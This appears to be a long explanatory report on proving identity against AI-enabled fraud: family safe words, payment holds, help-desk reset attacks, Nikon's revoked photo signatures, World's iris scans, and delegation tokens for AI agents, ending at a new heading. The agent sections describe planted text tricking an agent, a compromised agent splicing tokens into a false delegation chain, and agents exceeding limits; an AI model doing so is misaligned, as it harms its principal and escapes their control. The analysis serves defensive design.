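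A bank can delay a payment even when the customer sees no need for it. In Starling Bank's survey, 8% of British adults said they would send whatever a caller in a relative's voice needed, even if the call seemed strange. Advice about asking questions won't protect people who would pay despite their doubts, but a held payment might. Customers seem willing to accept delays. In Scotiabank's *Younger Canadians most confident in spotting AI-scams*, 71% of Canadians agreed that banks should have more time to process transactions to prevent fraud.

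Swindlers try to get past bank checks by persuading customers to lie to their bank. Nationwide (2026), a British building society, lists this among the tactics of callers who pose as bank staff. The customer might say that the payment is for a friend or relative, which gives the bank a plausible explanation from the genuine account holder. A second approver in the family is harder to mislead, because a sister, for example, can check whether her brother needs the money.

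### The cost to honest callers

Any rule that delays a scammer also delays help for a real relative in trouble. Friends Against Scams argues that "real emergencies survive a pause". That is true of most requests for money, since a grandson held at a police station will still be there an hour later. It is less true of a daughter stranded at night in an unfamiliar city, and a company that misses a payment deadline while waiting for a second signature may lose a contract.

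The greatest harm may come from people who stop answering altogether. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) reports a survey of 1,614 American adults by Truecaller, which sells call-screening software. Of those surveyed, 82% said they had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. Truecaller benefits from alarming figures, but focus group participants made the same complaint. One man's grandson had told him that anyone with something important to say would leave a message, and participants who followed such advice missed urgent medical notices.

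Calling back inconveniences honest callers much less than ignoring them does, because they still get through a few minutes later. Families can reduce the effect of the delay by agreeing on an amount that any member may send at once, without verifying the request. If the limit is $100, a stranded daughter can get a taxi while her parents try to reach her, and a swindler who fools them takes $100 instead of their savings.

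## Who issues, recovers and revokes the proof

A mother and daughter who forget their safe word can choose another the next time they meet. The word has no issuer who could withdraw it. But a million strangers who wanted to recognise each other this way would need about 500 billion separate secrets, one for each pair. If they all trust one issuer instead, as a border guard trusts the government that issued a stranger's passport, each person needs only a credential and a copy of the issuer's public key.

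Everyone depends on the issuer. It can refuse people, keep records on them and cancel their credentials. If an impostor deceives the issuer, everyone who trusts it is deceived too. Supporters of issuers think law, competition and cryptography can limit these dangers. Sceptics doubt it, and would settle for methods that work only among people who know each other.

### Resetting the account instead of breaking the key

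A reset procedure has to work for someone who has lost the usual proof, so an attacker who never had that proof can try it too. If an attacker has a chance k of breaking the key and a chance r of talking his way through the reset, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − (1 − k)(1 − r). With k at one in a billion and r at 5%, the attacker's overall chance is almost exactly 5%, and a longer key would not noticeably reduce it.

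The Co-op, a British retailer, lost control of an account this way in April 2025. Rob Elsey, its head of digital and information technology, described the attack to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). In outline, it went as follows:

1. The attackers contacted the company, posing as an employee who needed an account reset.
2. They answered several security questions correctly, and the account was theirs.
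3. About an hour later they began to misuse it. The Co-op's software noticed within minutes and restricted the account, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts.
4. The following week, software that the attackers had left in the network tried to contact their website, the usual step before ransomware arrives. The Co-op blocked the connection and rebuilt about 40 important systems.

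Service returned after about two weeks. The attackers had also copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth, which other organisations may use as answers to security questions. Marks & Spencer suffered a more damaging attack that spring, which its chairman also blamed on impersonation (Taaffe-Maguire, 2025, *Cyber attack on M&S involved 'sophisticated impersonation', chairman says*).

A reset can also give an attacker lasting access. Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes callers who get an employee's password reset, add their own authenticator to the account, and open the payroll software to redirect the employee's salary. In a December 2025 case summarised in Briefly's *Payroll pirates conned the help desk, stole employee's pay*, the caller posed as a physician who could not log in and had patients waiting, and staff reset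 both the password and the second factor. Refusing such a request could delay patients' care if the caller is in fact a doctor.

Written procedures help only if they require something an impostor cannot look up. Clorox, the American bleach maker, is suing its help desk contractor, Cognizant, over a cyberattack in August 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the suit includes partial transcripts in which support staff reset passwords without checking who was calling. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of services, which it performed reasonably.

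Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the rules that Clorox says Cognizant ignored. Staff were supposed to send callers to a self-service tool. If it was unavailable, they were to ask for the caller's user name and manager's name, then email both the employee and the manager after the reset. A determined attacker could probably have found both answers. The email to the manager was the better safeguard, because the attacker had not just taken over the manager's account.

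### What a stricter reset costs

Suppose a company handles 10,000 reset requests a year and 20 come from impostors. Its security questions stop half the impostors and 2% of the honest callers, so ten impostors get in and about 200 employees are refused. The company then requires a photograph of an identity document and a live face check, which stop 99% of impostors and 10% of honest callers. Now an impostor gets in about once every five years, but about 1,000 employees are refused each year.

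A retailer that has just lost two weeks to an attack may think this tradeoff is worthwhile, because its employees can go to an office and see someone who knows them. A benefits agency has no one who knows its claimants, and those it refuses may lose their income.

Asking several trusted contacts to confirm a recovery can be safer and easier than relying on one. Suppose the real owner can reach and convince each contact 80% of the time, and an impostor can fool each one 20% of the time.

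| Approvals needed | Owner gets back in | Impostor gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring three of five contacts to approve a recovery is more reliable for the owner than depending on a single contact, and harder for an impostor to exploit. The contacts have to decide separately, as a second approver for payments does. The method also requires five reliable friends, which not everyone has.

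The organisation can also impose a waiting period. It notifies the owner through every address and number on file and completes the reset only after, say, three days without an objection. This would have exposed the false physician, but a real physician would have spent three days without access to patients' records.

### People who cannot pass the check

Strict checks turn away some groups of people more often than others. Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how blind and low-vision Americans prove their identity to government services in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, focusing on the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. They collected 1,091 Reddit posts, kept the 219 they judged relevant, and held hour-long Zoom interviews. The paper gives the number of interviewees as 16 in most places and 13 in others.

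Some interviewees could not complete checks that take a sighted person a minute. One woman had to leave the sign-in page to fetch a code from her email. When she returned, she had to enter everything again, and the site sent a new code. Another could not take a photograph of her identity card that the software would accept. It gave her no usable explanation, and she lost access to her benefit letters.

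Some people found ways around these obstacles. One man rested his camera at elbow height to keep it steady, then used AI software that reads text aloud to check that he had photographed the right side of the card. Others had to give up some security. The terminals at Social Security offices had no Braille or raised buttons, so people brought a friend to read the screen and said their Social Security numbers aloud in the waiting room. One woman gave false answers to security questions because the true ones might appear in an obituary. That is sensible, but anyone who forgets their invented answers is locked out.

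Oommen and Sharma argue that an inaccessible check is also an insecure one, because people who need the benefit hand their details to a helper or use a less secure channel rather than give up. The interviews support this well, though they cannot show how often people do this, and the Reddit posts include problems that sighted people have too.

AI makes the conflict worse. Several interviewees relied on the telephone because it was the one channel they could use without help, and voice cloning makes agencies less willing to trust it. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would stop verifying identity by phone for many services. People would have to use a website or visit an office, and the agency was also closing offices. After protests it exempted applications for disability benefits, income support and Medicare. According to a think tank that Oommen and Sharma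 cite, in 35 states more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office.

One interviewee's family had already agreed on code words after hearing of fake emergency calls to older people she knew, including a neighbour who lost $15,000. The code words need no camera, screen or issuer, but they don't help in her dealings with the government because she shares no secret with the clerk.

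The interviewees wanted several ways to prove who they were, none of them compulsory. Many of their complaints were about poor design rather than the type of check. One man could use Apple's Face ID unaided because it guides the user with sound and vibration, but he needed sighted help with the face check of ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies. Another interviewee had successfully shown her documents to a trained employee on a video call and wished the government offered the same. But the Co-op's attackers exploited this kind of human fallback, and real-time face swaps make video calls less safe. An agency that offers a human fallback has to train its staff to resist impostors, and some will still get through.

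People without documents face a more basic problem, because they may be unable to enrol at all, and every later step depends on enrolment. Better cameras or clearer instructions will not help them. Even if an issuer makes an exception and enrols them, a reset that asks for a passport will shut them out again. Someone with documents but no smartphone can use a card or a small hardware key, if the service accepts it. The EU regulation behind the European identity wallets makes them voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people without one. How well that works will depend on whether services keep enough staff to run the alternative.

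### How Nikon withdrew its signatures

Issuers must also be able to cancel credentials that they should never have trusted. Nikon had to do this within weeks of introducing signed photographs. On 27 August 2025, it released software that let its Z6III camera attach provenance records to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organisations and other users who need a high level of trust. By 4 September, it had confirmed a flaw.

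PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts how a photographer, Adam Horshack, discovered that the camera would sign images it had not taken when it was in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. Without breaking the signature scheme or stealing a key, he first got it to sign a photograph from a camera that lacked the signing feature. He then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's own file format, and the camera signed that too.

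Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped it from issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's website. Later in September, Nikon therefore announced that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. In its email to registered photographers, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, Nikon said that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance."

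Cancelling everything was harsh but hard to avoid. If a thief steals a signing key, pictures with a reliable time stamp from before the theft can remain valid. But Nikon's flaw had been there from the first day, so no date separated the safe signatures from the doubtful ones. A photographer who had used the feature honestly in its first week was left with a record no better than the pug picture's. She could still vouch for her picture herself, but a repaired camera could not supply a signature from the moment she took it.

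Meanwhile, many checking programs kept accepting the pug picture. The common software could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but did not do so by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his false pictures failed verification. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

Some developers deliberately leave out the live check for withdrawn certificates. Encypher, a checking program with a 2026 release, contacts no server when it examines a file. It uses only the evidence about the certificate that the signer attached, so it works offline and gives the same result every time. But evidence attached before a withdrawal will still show the certificate as good. Looking up the certificate's current status avoids this problem, though it can reveal to the server which certificate someone is checking,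 and when. A downloaded list of withdrawn certificates reveals less, but goes out of date between downloads.

### Regulators and World's iris scans

World shows why privacy regulators worry about issuers. To detect a second enrolment, it must keep something from the first iris scan.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, temporarily banned the iris scans in 2024, and the National Court upheld the ban. Tools for Humanity, the company behind the scans, then added age checks and an option to delete one's iris code, the string of numbers computed from the scan. It also made a binding promise not to operate in Spain for a time, according to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*.

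In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator decided that World, which has its European headquarters there, did not comply with EU data protection law. According to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*, World's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said that the decision concerned an old database of iris codes that the company no longer kept. World now encrypts each code, splits it into three pieces stored separately and deletes the original.

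A simple scheme of this kind could split the digit 7 into 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. The first two pieces are random, so anyone with only two of the three learns nothing about the digit. The organisations that hold the pieces can still jointly compare a newcomer's iris with everyone else's. Splitting the data makes a theft much less dangerous, but people still have to trust the organisations not to pool their pieces for some other purpose.

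Colombia's response was the strictest. On 3 October 2025, its regulator ordered World to close permanently and delete its iris data, less than two months after World opened its largest store yet in Bogotá. Nearly two million people there had registered, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. World's operators appealed and lost. The order became final on 18 June 2026, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure*. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports the regulator's warning that the order binds any foreign firm handling Colombians' data.

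World also tried to return to Spain. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) quotes an email of 23 January in which the company announced its plans. The agency responded on 13 February with a formal warning that scanning irises and faces might break the law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* notes that the warning was a precaution, not a fine or a finding that World had broken the law. World had planned to start in Barcelona within days, but MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that it had postponed the launch by 16 February.

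These decisions protect people from an issuer, but they can also leave its users without support. The AEPD fined another identity company, Yoti, €950,000 over biometric data, and Yoti withdrew its app from Spanish stores on 10 September 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates, and that a court appeal might bring it back. An identity app becomes less safe over time without security updates. Deletion can also cause problems if World erases a Colombian's iris code but the credential keeps working, because the same person could then enrol again in another country and hold two credentials.

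### Names in provenance records

An issuer can also gain power over people who publish. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the American research group World Privacy Forum, examines how Content Credentials can connect a picture to a named person. An optional identity statement lets photographers prove that they control a digital identity and state their role in making the file. A company or a government can issue that identity.

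Some photographers want to be identified because it keeps their names attached to their work, but others do not. The C2PA standard lets people choose which details to include and remove only some of them later, and a company that builds the standard into a product can override those choices. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that removed details may remain accessible and that governments might abuse the system.

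The World Privacy Forum also found that software may treat a file without a record as less trustworthy. This weakens the claim that taking part is voluntary. If editors and platforms come to prefer signed pictures, a photographer under a repressive government will have to choose between being believed and staying safe. A publisher can protect its sources by signing in its own name, but someone filming alone lacks that protection. The Forum's review, whose research ended in mid-2025, describes what the system makes possible but documents no cases of abuse.

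### Several issuers, unlinkable proofs and offline checks

Having several issuers means that one closure or refusal doesn't have to exclude anyone. A Colombian who could no longer use World might turn to an issuer that checks documents. Competition also gives issuers a reason to treat people well. But more issuers give an attacker more reset desks to try, and a service that accepts them all is only as safe as the issuer that is easiest to deceive. A service that wants to limit people to one account also has to accept a higher limit, because one person can hold a credential from each issuer.

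Unlinkable proofs prevent the issuer from tracking people but make it harder to cancel or replace a credential. Suppose a thief copies Nadia's secret number, 5, which gives her the pseudonyms 13 at the forum and 16 at the marketplace. The issuer cannot add 5 to a list of stolen secrets because it never saw the number. Nadia could publish it herself if she has a backup. Both sites could then block the thief, but anyone could also calculate that 13 and 16 belonged to the same person.

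Cryptographers can avoid this by having the issuer include a serial number in each credential. Nadia's phone then proves that its number is not on the cancelled list, without revealing the number. This stops the thief and keeps her accounts separate. But the issuer knows which number it gave her, so it can shut her out of every site at once, which it couldn't do under the original design.

Replacing a lost secret also changes the holder's pseudonyms. If the issuer signs a new secret for Nadia, say 9, her pseudonym at the forum becomes 18 and she loses her old account there. A banned user could also return by claiming to have lost a phone. An issuer could limit replacements to one a year, but that would deny a second replacement to honest people who lose two phones in a year.

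Offline alternatives include a printed recovery code, a person who vouches for someone, and a counter where staff check documents. They help people who have no smartphone or cannot use a camera. A printed code is cheap and needs no call centre, but a burglar can use it and a fire can destroy it. At a counter, an impostor has to appear in person for each victim and risks arrest. But honest people also have to make the trip, which is hard for those who live far away or cannot travel. Opening counters in post offices and libraries would shorten the journey, but more staff would need training and impostors would have more clerks to try to deceive.

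## How an AI agent can prove whom it acts for

Anyone dealing with an AI agent may need to know that it is an agent, which agent it is, whom it acts for, and what that principal has allowed it to do. An agent has no face to compare with a passport, and even perfect proof of which software it is would not show whom it acts for.

An agent's credentials sometimes need to show its limitations as well as whom it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a physician's agent logs in to a medical website with the physician's own credentials. The site gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent had presented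 credentials that listed its limitations, the site could have asked for a person to review the video.

### Acting as someone and acting for someone

The easiest way to give an agent access to an account is to give it the password. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at NIST, reports that this has quickly become common with both personal and work accounts. The agent signs in as the person it acts for, so the website records everything it does as that person's activity. If $2,000 then leaves a bank account, the bank cannot tell whether the customer or the agent sent it.

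*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates its principal has all the principal's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from the principal there. Its access may still be limited, for example to one hour, but the records name only the principal. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it is using rights the principal has lent it.

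Ordinary programs already use delegation. Under the OAuth standard, someone who lets a calendar app read their airline bookings signs in on the airline's own page and approves the request. The airline's server then gives the app an access token, a credential that works only for the bookings, and the app never learns the password. According to *AI Identity*, using OAuth for agents without changes leads either to impersonation or to fixed keys that allow far too much.

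Agents that operate a web browser are a harder case because they click the same buttons as a person and never ask for a token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the sign-in standards body OpenID Foundation, describes their actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's. NIST expects more difficulty with consumers than with employees, since a shop has little control over its customers' agents. It warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

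### Three credentials for one hotel room

South and colleagues build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. Their scheme uses three credentials:

- The user's ID token identifies the human. The company that runs the user's account signs it, as it does for an everyday sign-in.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations.
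- The delegation token connects the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it.

Suppose that Nadia wants her agent to book one hotel room for up to $400 by Friday 11 December.

1. She signs in to her account provider and receives an ID token.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, which issues an agent-ID token containing the agent's public key.
3. Her phone writes a delegation token. It contains digests of the other two tokens, permission for one hotel booking, the $400 limit, the Friday deadline and a web address for checking whether she has withdrawn the grant. She reads the terms and her phone signs them.
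4. The agent finds a room for $380 and sends the hotel all three tokens.

South and colleagues leave some of these details open. Putting the agent's public key in its token is one way to stop a thief from using a copy of it.

The toy RSA key from earlier, with public key (3, 33) and private key 7, can show what the signature on Nadia's phone protects. The digests of the two ID tokens are 12 and 9. The phone adds these to the number of bookings, the limit and the date: 12 + 9 + 1 + 400 + 11 = 433. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, and the signature on 4 is 16. The hotel's software computes the same sum and cubes 16 to get 4,096. Both numbers leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, so the signature matches. If the agent had raised its limit to $500, the sum would be 533, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the hotel would reject the token. A real digest would also catch an increase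 of exactly $33, which this toy one misses.

The hotel's software checks five things:

- The provider's signatures on the two ID tokens are valid.
- Nadia's signature on the delegation token is valid, and its digests match the two ID tokens.
- The agent can sign a fresh challenge with its private key.
- The booking is for one room, costs no more than $400 and comes before the deadline.
- Nadia has not withdrawn the grant.

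If Nadia's trip is cancelled on Wednesday, she withdraws the grant on her provider's website. Her signature remains mathematically valid, so the withdrawal works only if the hotel looks up the grant's status. A hotel that skips this step, or relies on an answer it saved an hour earlier, could still accept the booking. The deadline limits how long this risk lasts. If the agent has already booked, Nadia has to cancel under the hotel's usual terms.

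The limit of one booking is harder to enforce than the $400 limit. The agent could send the same tokens to two hotels, both would find them valid, and Nadia could owe $800. The service that records withdrawn grants could prevent this by also counting uses, so the second hotel would see that the grant had already been used. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends such limits on the number of operations, partly because news of a withdrawal may arrive late. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that standard OAuth tokens do not account for what an agent has already done. They also do not restrict combinations of permitted actions, so an agent allowed to read documents and send email could email a confidential document to an outsider.

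Any program can check that a $380 room is within a $400 limit, but Nadia might prefer to ask for "somewhere quiet near the station", which is harder to check. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such wishes into exact rules, which the user corrects and approves. They leave testing of the translation to future work and concede that users may miss subtle errors. Exact rules also limit the damage if someone tricks the agent with planted text, although the agent could still book a bad room within the $400 limit.

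The scheme gives account providers more power. Nadia's provider could see which hotels asked about her agent and when. She might also have to sign in separately for each service the agent uses. South and colleagues discuss an alternative in which users hold signed credentials themselves and show each service only the facts it needs. This is more private, but there are fewer ready-made tools for renewing and cancelling these credentials.

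### Existing login standards or new agent identifiers

Some engineers want to treat an agent like any other software that needs an account. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to demonstrate how companies can use existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect for agents. They ask the public how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie its identity to a human's. Their first project would cover only agents inside organisations and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, and a hotel would see Nadia's agent as one of those.

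*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Its six authors work for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Okta and other companies. Under the draft, each agent gets its own short-lived credentials. The user signs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves the agent's request. The resulting access token has separate fields for the agent ("client_id") and the user ("sub", for subject), and a service must consider both before allowing anything. If the agent later needs more access, the server that issues the tokens must record the user's approval, so clicking "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough.

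According to the draft's status page, an IETF working group adopted this draft and had replaced it with its own version by 9 September 2026. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the idea, not that it is a standard. An advantage of Kasselman and colleagues' approach is that many companies already run the necessary servers.

Other engineers think agents need more than an account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* says current standards work well for one agent using several tools inside a company, but are inadequate when agents cross company boundaries or pass work to other agents. It recommends that an agent's identity include its model, version and capabilities, so that a service can judge the risk. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes adding agent identities and rules for delegation to the existing sign-in standard.

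*AIP* (2026) argues for a separate agent identity protocol. It objects that OAuth needs a server in every organisation and prior arrangements between them, and that only the server can narrow an agent's permissions. The standard by Jones and colleagues allows a record of the original chain when one token is exchanged for another, so *AIP* overstates its case when it claims that the exchange leaves none. *AIP* still prefers OAuth for a person using a service within one organisation.

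A new identifier is of little use unless it can be traced to someone accountable. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools, let any program register itself with a server and receive an identifier. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, this created many anonymous clients with no link to a real developer or company. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (May 2026) instead describes a file in which an agent's operator publishes its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and public keys. The operator writes this file itself, so a website still has to decide whether to believe the stated purpose.

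The two approaches may be converging. In June, a revision of the IETF draft took the file's fields from an OAuth registry and added one section for agents.

### Chains of agents

Nadia's travel planner might pass the hotel search to a specialised booking agent. Jones and colleagues provide an "act" field, short for actor, to record this. The planner gives its token to an authorization server, which issues a new one for the booking agent:

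| Field in the new token | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "sub" | Nadia | The principal |
| "act" | Booking agent | Who is acting now |
| "act" inside "act" | Travel planner | Who acted before |

The hotel can see the whole chain, but under the standard it may base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as the planner, are "informational only". The hotel also relies on the server for this history, since the planner and the booking agent do not have to sign their own steps.

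That history may be wrong, because the standard requires the server to check that Nadia's token and the booking agent's token are each valid, but not that they belong to the same task. A compromised agent could combine genuine tokens from two different jobs and receive a properly signed record of a delegation that never happened. A token can include a field listing who may act for its subject, which makes this harder, but the field is optional.

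Cancelling one agent's access may also fail to cancel the access it passed on to others. Exchanging a token does not link the new token to the old one, so if Nadia cancels the planner's access, the booking agent's token may still work until it expires.

*Bounded Agents* observes that an accurate history does not limit what the next agent may do either. For safety, each agent should pass on no more authority than it has. If Nadia allows $400 and the planner allows the booking agent $350, the limit for the whole chain is the smallest amount, $350. Likewise, the earliest deadline applies, and only permissions granted at every step remain valid. OAuth lets a server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to.

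*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that enforces the rule. Each agent signs the grant it passes on, and the checking software works back from the last agent to the original grant. At every step it checks that the signature is valid, that the grant became no wider, and that nobody has withdrawn it. If the booking agent tried to give a payment agent a limit of $500, the software would reject the request as malformed. Longer chains need more lookups, so they are more likely to fail. If each lookup had a 1% chance of failing, a chain of five would fail about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵).

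Some tokens avoid the lookups by letting their holder restrict them without contacting a server. In one design, macaroons, the issuer computes a code from the grant and a secret key. An agent can add a restriction and compute a new code from the old one, but cannot reverse the calculation to remove a restriction. *AIP* notes that anyone who checks a macaroon needs the issuer's secret key, and could use it to forge others. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* adds that once agents have passed such tokens along, there is no clear way to cancel them all at once.

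Instructions can also lose details as agents pass them on. The planner might ask for "a hotel in Lyon" and leave out the user's $400 limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how such summaries can produce an action that is properly authenticated but no longer connected to what the user authorised. Attaching a signed copy of the limit to the task would prevent a booking over $400, but not one for the wrong night.

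Several 2026 drafts try to repair the "act" field. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to use it in different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors. Its June revision includes options that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor, because a company may not want outsiders to know which agents it uses. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (IETF, 2026) would add a separate field to record delegations. Companies that build long chains now may have to change them when the IETF settles on one approach.

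### Signed requests to websites

A website may want to know which company's agent is visiting even when no user has an account there. Programs usually identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy, or by network addresses that may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests instead:

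1. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent adds that address to each request and signs it, along with the website's name, the current time and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and decides how to treat the request. It can save the keys for later visits.

An attacker can replay the minimum signature. Suppose Nadia's agent asks a hotel's website for a list of rooms. The signature covers the website's name but not the action requested, so anyone who obtained the request, perhaps from a log, could attach the signature to a booking on the same site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can prevent most misuse by also signing the type of request, the exact page and a digest of the content, but the draft makes this optional.

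A valid signature shows only that someone with the provider's key signed the request. It doesn't name Nadia or show that she authorised anything. Meunier and Major also acknowledge that a provider can abandon one web address and set up another, so blocking a dishonest provider may not work for long. They aim to help honest agents identify themselves to websites.

The proposal became an IETF working group draft in September 2026, but it is not yet a finished standard. The draft allows for an older format still in circulation, which shows that some agents already use the proposal. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, which could speed adoption.

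*Identity Management for Agentic AI* expects that websites may admit agents that identify themselves and restrict anonymous ones. This could shut out people who have good reasons not to reveal which service they use. The working group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) included a proposal for anonymous authentication, which might let a website recognise an acceptable agent without learning which one it is.

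### Signed purchase mandates

Shops and payment companies need proof that a customer agreed to a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* explains it, uses two signed records called mandates. For Nadia's trip, they would work as follows:

- The intent mandate records her instruction: one hotel room, up to $400, by Friday.
- The cart mandate records the actual purchase: this hotel, these dates, $380. Nadia signs it when she approves the booking.

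If Nadia authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, as long as the booking meets her conditions exactly. She then doesn't have to answer her phone every time a price changes. But in a dispute, the mandates would show only that she set the conditions, not that she saw the booking. If she had forgotten to ask for a refundable rate, a non-refundable room for $380 would still meet her conditions.

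A related proposal, KYAPay, combines verified identity details and payment information in one token, so that an agent can use a service where its principal has no account. This saves time, but it gives the service more information than an ordinary booking might require.

AP2 was new in October 2025. By July 2026, Kasselman and colleagues had cited both AP2 and another system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. A small hotel may therefore have to support more than one format or rely on a booking site to do it. Until one of these happens, the agent will probably type in a card number, and the hotel will know no more about this customer than about any other online customer.

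### Who pays when an agent exceeds its limits

Suppose the agent books a $600 room. Under a legal rule called apparent authority, an agent's actions may bind its principal if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. The rule developed for human agents, and South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply it to AI. They argue that a delegation token would reduce the uncertainty. The hotel could have read the $400 limit in the token, so it would have a weaker claim that the booking looked authorised.

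Companies are less able to deny responsibility for their own agents. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website's chatbot had given a customer, but it lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's service. A person who receives a promise from a company's AI agent should therefore keep a copy, along with any evidence that the agent belonged to the company.

### When an agent phones or writes to a person

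Few people have software that can read a delegation token, so an agent that phones them has to identify itself in words. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An honest agent might begin, "I'm an AI assistant calling for Nadia." The listener hears what is calling and for whom, but has no proof of either, because a scammer could say the same thing.

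Some banks already let customers use their app to check that a call is from the bank's staff, and the same check could work for an agent that claims to represent a company. Suppose Nadia's hospital has an agent call her about an appointment. She opens the hospital's app, which shows the reason for the call and the code 4821, and asks the caller for the code. As with a safe word, she must not say it first. A scammer would have to get into the hospital's system or her account to learn the code.

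The app should also show what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent is calling only to change an appointment, a request for card details is a warning sign even when the code is correct.

Checking is harder when the agent represents a private person. When Nadia's agent calls a clinic, the receptionist doesn't have Nadia's app, but can call her on the number in her file or send a message to her patient account: "Your assistant wants to move your appointment to Tuesday at 10. Do you agree?" Nadia needs to know the exact change, because a general request to approve her assistant could cover anything. An OpenID standard automates this kind of check by sending the request to the user's phone.

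Calling every principal would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so the check should depend on what could go wrong. A restaurant can take a booking from an unknown agent as readily as from an unknown person, and ask for a deposit if it fears false bookings. The clinic might let an agent ask about opening hours without a check, call Nadia before moving an appointment, and release medical records only after she signs in herself. If she uses the same agent often, she could register it with the clinic in advance and say which requests it may make.

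The same approach works for email. The recipient can write to an address they already have for the principal instead of replying to the agent. Copying the principal into the reply is not enough if the agent supplied the address.

### Humans who pose as agents

A swindler can phone a mother and claim to be her daughter's AI assistant. He doesn't need to clone the daughter's voice, and he has an excuse for not knowing the safe word or any family memories. He can also say the daughter is in a police cell and cannot come to the phone. Calling her daughter or another relative should expose him, even if the mother can't tell whether she is talking to a person or a machine.

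Agent credentials do not rule out a human sender either. In the scheme by South and colleagues, the agent's owner controls its keys, so Nadia could write a booking request herself and sign it as her agent. The hotel would probably not care, because she authorised the booking either way.

Whether a person or an agent is acting matters when a service treats the two differently. For example, a shop might let agents make more requests per minute than people. It also matters if a customer who regrets a purchase blames it on the software, or if someone pays for automated translation of private documents and objects to a stranger reading them.

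Tests cannot reliably expose a human posing as an AI agent. If a website sets a problem that only AI software could solve in a second, the person can use AI software to solve it. A personhood credential can show that a real person is involved, but there is no equivalent credential to show that no one is involved. Kasselman and colleagues describe systems that check which software is running, sometimes with evidence from the hardware, before giving an agent its credentials. These checks provide stronger evidence, but a person could still tell genuine agent software exactly what to send.

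Services can avoid much of the problem by holding the principal responsible for anything signed with the agent's key, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They can also set limits per principal rather than per agent, so that neither a person posing as an agent nor someone with 50 agents gets extra access. When the concern is privacy, as with the translated documents, the customer has to rely on a contract and inspections of the company, because the agent's signature is the same whether or not a person read the text.

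## What happens to secrets and credentials when agents hold them

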